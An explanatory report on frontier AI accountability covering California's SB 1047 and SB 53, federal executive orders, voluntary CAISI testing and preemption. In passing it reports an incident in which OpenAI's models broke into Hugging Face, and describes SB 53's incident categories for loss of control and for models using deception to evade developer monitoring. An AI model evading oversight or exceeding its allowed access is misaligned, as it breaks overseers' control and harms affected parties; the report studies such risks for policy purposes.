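# Frontier AI safety law in California and federal executive action on AI safety checks: who holds developers to account

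## What accountability means here, and what governors, presidents and legislatures can do

A few companies build the most capable AI models in the United States, and no single authority oversees them. California relies on statutes such as SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The White House relies on executive orders to ask developers to submit models for voluntary testing and to oppose state AI laws. In June 2026 the federal government also forced two models off the market. Congress could settle the matter for the whole country but has not. The dispute is about both safety and which government has the authority to require it.

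### Frontier models and their developers

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Under this definition, a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next.

A law needs a more stable threshold for deciding which models it covers. SB 53 uses computing power and covers foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The June 2026 federal order uses a model's capabilities in cyber operations, which government experts measure in a classified process. A developer can count operations before training begins, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. A capability test is a better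 guide, but it needs somebody competent to run it.

The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other American developers, though Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The risks that worry governments include deliberate misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and malfunction, which at the extreme could mean losing human control over a system. Wider social effects such as mass job loss are also a concern, but they play little part in the cases here.

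### Four questions about accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. This definition is narrower than the word's use in political speech, where it often means little more than good conduct.

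The consequences can include a fine, but Bovens also counts bad publicity, pressure to resign and a veto over the actor's decisions. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same idea to AI and illustrates it with Magna Carta, the charter that constrained the king of England in 1215. The charter provided for a body of 25 barons, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress. If he refused, the barons could enforce the charter with arms. For an AI developer, the definition amounts to four questions: whom the developer answers to, for what conduct, who checks, and what follows if the developer fails.

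In United States drug approval, a manufacturer answers to the Food and Drug Administration and must show that a new drug is safe and effective for its intended use. The company runs the clinical trials, and the agency's staff review the data and can inspect the trial sites. If the evidence falls short, the agency refuses approval and the company cannot legally sell the drug.

Kun points out that car companies, by contrast, cannot refuse inspection by state-approved mechanics, because the law requires it. The inspector may still be a private business. California's 2026 plan for independent verification organizations is similar in that private bodies would assess AI systems and the state would decide which bodies are fit to do so.

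Publication alone is not enough for accountability in this sense. Bovens treats openness as a precondition, since a published document may never reach a reader with the duty to examine it or the power to respond. This limit applies to frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they assess, manage and reduce catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found discretionary language and deferred commitments in them, and concluded that current practice suits internal learning and experiment better than outside scrutiny. The paper also notes that SB 53 makes developers liable for violating their own published commitments. However, developers still write much of the standard by which the state will judge them.

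Bovens regards accountability as retrospective, in that actors answer for what they have already done, though they may behave better beforehand because they expect to be judged. Much of the argument over frontier models, however, concerns checks before release, when no harm has yet occurred and the evidence consists of test results. A power to block a release would still fit the definition, as a veto, but the forum's task would be harder because it would have to judge a danger that may never materialize.

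Kun describes two obstacles for the forum doing the checking. Those who control AI are powerful and may refuse to answer, and they know more than the forum can find out. Disclosure can narrow this gap in knowledge, but it may also expose trade secrets or details that make a system less safe once disclosed.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that customers, rather than governments, could do a good part of the work of holding developers to account. Hospitals and banks have to defend their decisions to patients and regulators, so they have reason to buy from a developer that can show who checked a system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome. The paper concedes that this works only if buyers, insurers and owners ask for that evidence. If they don't, a company that pays for good governance gets nothing in return, and only the law can hold its competitors to the same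 standard. Kun thinks neither the market nor the law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. Customer pressure also does little for people who aren't party to the sale, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model helped to carry out.

### What statutes and executive orders can do

A legislature can impose duties directly on companies. Within constitutional limits, a statute can require a developer to publish information, file reports, admit inspectors or stop an activity, and it remains in force after the governor or president who signed it leaves office.

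An executive order is a written directive from a president or governor, mainly to the officials who work for them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that a president's order has legal force only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. An order that compels a private company to do something usually has to be based on a statute.

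One such statute, the Defense Production Act, has been important for AI. It allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and to require companies to put national defense contracts first. President Trump invoked it in April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, to keep meat and poultry processors operating.

The leading case on the limits of presidential power concerns steel. In 1952 President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills, to prevent a strike from halting production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Courts now rely mostly on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who placed presidential acts on a scale:

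- The president's power is greatest where Congress has authorized the act.
- It is uncertain where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority.
- It is weakest where the act goes against the will of Congress.

An order that only invites companies to cooperate largely avoids this test because it compels nobody. This helps explain why so much federal AI policy is formally voluntary.

Orders are also easy to undo. A later president can generally revoke or amend them, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on a power Congress delegated. Congress can instead make an order last by writing its content into a statute.

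Governors work under similar constraints. The California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT* describes a governor's orders as policy directives to state agencies. These orders can still affect companies indirectly. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new procurement standards and vendor certifications for the AI systems that the state uses, which affects any developer that wants to sell to the state. An emergency widens a governor's powers, but the National Law Review's *What Authority Exactly Does The Governor Have Under The Emergency Services Act?* interprets California's emergency statute as giving the governor power to carry out that statute, not a general power to make law. A governor therefore needs the legislature to impose a new duty on every frontier developer.

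### When federal law displaces state law

Congress can also override the states. Lawyers call this preemption, and it rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, describe the forms it takes:

- Express preemption: a federal statute or regulation contains explicit language that overrides state law.
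- Conflict preemption: a company cannot comply with both federal and state law, or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve.
- Field preemption: federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that no room remains for the states. Nuclear safety is an example.

In all of these, courts look above all to the purpose of Congress. They have sometimes started by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over matters such as health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. Supporters of broad preemption want uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value state policy experiments, closer democratic control and the right of injured people to sue under state law.

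An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself because it is not an act of Congress. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) argues that the Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state AI rules by order and that Congress has delegated none. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, agrees and adds that the December 2025 federal order against state AI laws does not purport to preempt them. A president can instead send government lawyers to challenge state laws in court, threaten to withhold federal grants, or ask agencies to consider regulations that would preempt state laws. Bullock doubts that existing federal regulations will preempt many of the state laws in question. There are few federal rules on AI for a state law to conflict with.

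### From compulsory reports to voluntary testing

For a time, the federal government had a compulsory scheme. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to obtain information from developers. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It defined these broadly as large, widely applicable models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, economic security, or public health or safety. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) and how they protected both from theft or attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers probe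 a model for dangerous behaviour, on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to replicate itself.

Until the government set a technical definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that SB 53 later adopted, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too. Developers answered to the Commerce Department, but chiefly for the information they supplied. The reporting section did not require models to meet a safety standard or developers to get approval before release.

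The scheme lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and did not need a vote in Congress to do so. The order was one of 78 executive actions that the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled.

Voluntary testing of AI models continued after the change of president. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026. By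 then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can see the model's underlying capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

This arrangement is strong on who does the checking, because it gives government specialists direct access to the model, which the 2023 order did not provide for. It is much weaker on what happens after the checks. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no power to delay a release. The public also learns little. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public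 transparency about the tests.

Even critics of heavy regulation and AI developers disagree about whether testing should stay voluntary. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that it should, because a government that can hold up a release can extract concessions from the developer, and a demand for safeguards against cyberweapons could over time become a demand about what a model may say. Loesel's example is China, where algorithm registration and security reviews grew into a licensing system. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, and suggests that such a rule would also favour large, well-funded firms. The two positions are closer than they look, because Loesel's worry is about the discretion of officials,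 which a statute with published criteria and access to the courts could limit in a way that an informal understanding cannot.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute specifically governs frontier AI development. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the White House's National Policy Framework of March 2026 as a set of recommendations to Congress. In July, the Congressional Research Service still presented mandatory testing before release as an option for Congress. Developers remain subject to more general laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these, on export controls, to act against Anthropic in June 2026.

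### The cases in order

- September 2024: Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, and the expert report that followed in 2025.
- September 2025: California's SB 53, with its published frameworks, incident reports and penalties.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.
- June 2, 2026: President Trump's executive order on voluntary testing before release.
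- June 2026: the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the delayed general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.
- 2026: the incident involving Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI.
- September 18, 2026: Governor Newsom's order on outside oversight, part of a plan for licensed verifiers, shutdown orders and limits on AI that builds AI.
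- 2026: proposals for a binding federal law, still without a vote to enact one by early December.

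## SB 1047: the California bill vetoed in 2024, and the expert report that followed

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have legally required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, relies mainly on publication and reporting. The fight over SB 1047 and the expert report that Newsom commissioned when he vetoed it largely explain the change.

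### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It dealt only with "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

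The developer's duties began before the model existed:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the tests the developer would run and the conditions for a shutdown. The public would see a redacted copy, and the attorney general could demand the full one.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records good enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or even use it internally, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.
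- Every year, it had to hire an outside auditor, publish a redacted audit report, and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive.
- After a safety incident, it had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

The attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked a court to order the developer to stop. If a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model with $200 million of training compute, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's rules on audits and thresholds, but developers would not have needed its permission to release a model.

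### A duty of care and a duty to disclose

A duty to disclose requires a developer to tell the public or the state what it is doing, while a duty of care requires it to act carefully. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid. The developer publishes its safety plan, the test results and a frank warning, then releases the model without further safeguards because its plan does not forbid this. It has met a duty to disclose, but it has been negligent, since a careful developer would have fixed the problem or held the model back. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued to stop the release.

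A court would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care by looking at the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. No single factor was conclusive, so a developer that followed a weak protocol exactly could still be found in breach. A disaster alone would not have put a developer in breach if it had taken reasonable care.

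Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, point out that developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. SB 1047 would have added a public enforcer and a written protocol to judge the developer by, and would have let the state act before anybody was hurt. But somebody has to decide how much care is enough for a technology with few settled standards. A duty to disclose avoids setting that standard, but it leaves the developer to decide how much care to take.

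### The dispute over the bill

Supporters argued that the bill mostly turned existing promises into law. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers had committed to set limits for severe risks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Nobody could enforce these commitments. Russell and colleagues added that a company that takes precautions is at a disadvantage if its rivals are free to skip them. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill aimed to prevent, and that the question was whether AI would make it easier.

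Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, were two of the bill's best-known supporters. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" because it involved no licensing, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable for a catastrophe. In a separate op-ed that Wiener's office helped to arrange, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) also wrote that companies should not grade their own homework. That view is in some tension with supporting a bill that let companies assess their own risks. The bill's yearly audits partly addressed this, although each developer would have hired its own auditor.

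The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University led the academic opposition. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill* (2024), she objected that the bill would punish a model's original developer for other people's misuse, which no developer can fully predict. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill required only reasonable safeguards against a few extreme harms, and the bill's text supports his reading.

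Li's second objection, about open-source development, was stronger. She feared that programmers would not build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", so the shutdown duty would not have reached a copy that someone else had downloaded and was running. However, the developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from such copies and from some modified versions. The law professor Mark Lemley says in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that it is essentially impossible for open-source developers to track changes that others make. Eight House Democrats from California made a similar point in a letter quoted by Roll Call (2024), calling it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything that users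 do.

Supporters largely accepted that some open releases might not happen. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, and Russell and colleagues thought developers ought to hesitate before releasing a model that could do serious damage. The bill would therefore have burdened the most powerful open models, but not the small projects and university laboratories that Li wanted to protect. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold at the time.

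Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight Democrats, argued more broadly that standards and tests for AI safety were too undeveloped to support such a restrictive law, and that government should instead control the physical tools needed to make weapons. Undeveloped tests would make reasonable care hard to define, but developers rely on the same tests when they decide that a powerful model is safe enough to release. Lofgren and Eshoo also doubted that a state could keep out open models released elsewhere. In response to a separate warning that companies would leave California, Wiener said the bill would still apply to any business offering its services to Californians (Fortune, 2024). His answer addresses companies that threaten to leave, but not open models that Californians could download for free from a developer that does no business in the state.

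The two representatives did support the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting. Even among opponents, then, there was some agreement on disclosure.

NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that some of the bill's requirements went beyond the European Union's AI Act, while Bengio and colleagues described the bill as less restrictive than European rules. Both may be right, because the EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's. The bill would therefore have covered fewer models, even where it demanded more of each.

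OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that the federal government should act instead of the states. It argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear risks, that states would compete with them for scarce specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It was right about expertise, since knowledge of weapons is concentrated in the federal government. But it was comparing SB 1047 with a federal system that barely existed. OpenAI's letter cited President Biden's 2023 executive order as evidence of federal progress, and President Trump revoked that order five months later.

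### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener on several points. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He therefore did not accept OpenAI's argument. He objected to the bill's design because, in his view, it selected models by size, ignored how and where people used them, and was not based on enough evidence.

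Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger, and the experts he commissioned reached much the same conclusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of performance, and that newer models gain ability from extra computing while answering, which a count of training operations misses. Training compute also does not show how widely people will use a model.

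Still, SB 1047 used the threshold only to decide which developers had to test and plan, while the ban on release depended on the risk they found. The more serious problem was that a dangerous model could have fallen outside the bill if it cost too little to train. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million minimum was written into the statute and could change only with inflation.

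The argument for regulating use is less convincing for harms of this kind. Rules for hospitals or banks do little to stop a criminal from using a general-purpose model for mass destruction, and Russell and colleagues asked what the "application" would even be in such a case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the veto on related grounds, arguing that the state cannot enforce limits on use once a developer has built an unsafe system.

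Newsom's warning about a "false sense of security" is harder to test, because he gave no evidence that the public would mistake the bill for complete protection. The bill partly guarded against this by requiring each developer to assess, in its yearly statement, the risk that its own protocol would not be enough. If smaller models are just as dangerous, that is also a reason to widen the law, and in the meantime the veto left developers of the largest models without any of these duties. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

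The demand for evidence was more reasonable in September 2024 than it would have been a year later. By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Developers had published much of this evidence themselves and were free to stop doing so.

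### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead the work. The choice of Li was contentious because she had campaigned against the bill and, as Fortune (2024) reported, ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million. But Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, were among the draft's reviewers. The final version appeared on June 17, 2025, and took no position on any particular bill.

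Its central principle is "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should draw on their expertise while making sure others can check what they say. Bommasani and colleagues support this with the history of tobacco and oil companies, whose own research confirmed dangers they played down in public. They do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how long a company can withhold important findings when nobody else has access to them.

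The expert report starts with transparency because developers disclosed so little. In a 2024 index, the major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release. The report argues for public information on training data, safety and security practices, tests before release, and how people use the models. It also accepts that publication alone does not guarantee accountability.

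Outside assessment is meant to fill part of that gap. But many companies' terms of service prohibit independent safety research, and a researcher who exposes a flaw may lose access to the model or face legal action. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing. They also value assessors with no commercial ties to the developer. This is a stricter idea of independence than SB 1047's, which would have had the developer hire the auditor.

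The report suggests that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who expose dangerous conduct even when it breaks no law, such as releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy. SB 1047 had already proposed protecting employees and contractors who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether or not their employer had broken the law.

The report proposes a mixed system for reporting incidents, in which developers might have to report and users could choose to. It recommends keeping the list of reportable events short at first, so that officials don't miss serious incidents among minor complaints, and revising it as officials learn more. Compliance is a known weakness of reporting systems, since doctors and companies in other fields often fail to report even when the law requires it.

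Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious about thresholds than the veto message was. They would not use training compute alone, but they think it may work as an easy first filter, followed by a closer look at a model's measured abilities or its reach. SB 1047 imposed duties before training, so it needed a measure that was available by then, and a model's abilities and reach could not yet have been measured.

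The report did not recommend the parts of SB 1047 that would have constrained developers most: a statutory duty of care, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, a power to shut models down, a Board of Frontier Models, and penalties tied to the cost of training. It endorsed outside checking in general but did not recommend compulsory yearly audits. Within months, SB 53 took up much of the report's disclosure agenda, and California's 2026 proposals again included shutdown powers.

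## California's SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports and penalties

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law took effect on January 1, 2026. When he announced the signing, he spoke of "commonsense guardrails" and said the law built on the expert report he had commissioned (Governor of California, 2025). Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, left SB 1047's duty of care, yearly audits, shutdown requirement and ban on dangerous releases out of SB 53. The law mostly requires developers to publish safety information, report incidents and keep their published promises.

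### Which developers the act covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, one above the 10^26 threshold. A common rule of thumb allows about six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, and four more to work out how its parameters should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the estimate counts only these active parameters. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, it comes to:

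6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

This model is just over the threshold. Later training also counts, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.

The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company cannot avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

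| Provision | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements | On catastrophic risk | On catastrophic risk and on following its framework |
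| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel |
| Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident therefore breaks the law, but the act sets no civil penalty for it.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Developers rarely publish their exact computing use, so outsiders have to estimate it. By July, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a handful of models exceeded the threshold, and analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

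As with SB 1047, a risky model can fall below the threshold. Carnegie Endowment pointed out in October 2025 that the act would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although CAISI's tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions. It has to aim for definitions that people outside a company can verify, which is difficult with a count of training operations.

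### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. Building national, international and industry standards into the framework.
2. Setting thresholds to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. Applying safeguards based on the results.
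4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs new disclosures.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft, including by insiders.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
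9. Governing the company internally so that staff carry out these processes.
10. Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The act does not set a minimum standard for any of these. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers only have to say "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. They must also describe their approach to using third parties, but a statement that they use none might well comply. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the frameworks as having to include independent assessments, which is more than the statute requires.

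Once the framework is public, the developer has to comply with it. If a company promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and then skips the test for one model, it has broken California law, even though no law required it to make that promise. Before 2026, the same lapse would probably have led to little more than bad publicity.

A developer can also change its framework, and even weaken it, without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. This delay appears to let a developer relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule, and tell the public afterwards.

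### Reports on new models and on internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must give the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, any restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

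Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Such a model may still be dangerous, since developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Large developers must therefore send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries. The duty covers only assessments the developer has done, and how many it does depends on what it commits to in its own framework.

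The act bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about following their frameworks. The ban covers statements outside the required documents, so a misleading blog post could violate it. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

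Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, the act has no clause letting the attorney general demand that text, so the office must rely on its general powers of investigation.

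### Critical safety incidents

Developers of every size must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

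A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the risk. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports through a portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

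Only the deception category can apply before anyone or anything is harmed. If hackers copied the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon, the developer could not undo the theft, but it would have to tell the state only if the theft led to death or injury. The San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments to the bill removed the duty to report such thefts when they cause no physical harm.

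The exception for tests is reasonable because developers try to provoke deception so they can study it, and having to report every success might discourage them. But the list leaves out events that many people would expect a state to hear about. Officials told lawmakers that the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition excludes a cyberattack directed by a person,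 no matter how large. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack on critical infrastructure.

Cal OES must review developers' reports. It may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain them under California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized totals. Because the law covers so few developers, these totals may have to be very general to avoid identifying anyone. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after an incident.

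### Whistleblowers

People outside a company can rarely tell when it has skipped a test or misdescribed a risk, so SB 53 relies on employees to report it. California already protected any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or a superior. That protection now covers reports that a developer ignored its published framework, because SB 53 made doing so illegal.

The act's new whistleblower protection concerns dangers that break no law. It applies only to a "covered employee", one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority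 to deal with the problem, but not leaks to the press.

Courts may have to decide which employees the whistleblower protections cover. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risk. Contractors are probably excluded either way, although developers often hire them to attack their models in tests. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that a last-minute change also removed protection for outside evaluation organizations, which have fewer conflicts of interest than the company's own staff.

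Earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor, officer or board member. The San Francisco Public Press traced most of the narrowing to amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025. It also found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of any safety hazard. The Public Press goes too far in saying that SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs, since a catastrophic risk is by definition a danger that may not have caused harm yet. The threshold is the more serious problem, because a covered employee who believes a model could kill 40 people, through conduct that breaks no law, has no protection under the act for saying so.

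Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies worried about trade secrets and about unfair use of broad protections. These are real concerns, but the act protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, and it exempts employees' reports from public records requests. Extending the same protections to contractors would not have given anyone a right to publish a company's secrets.

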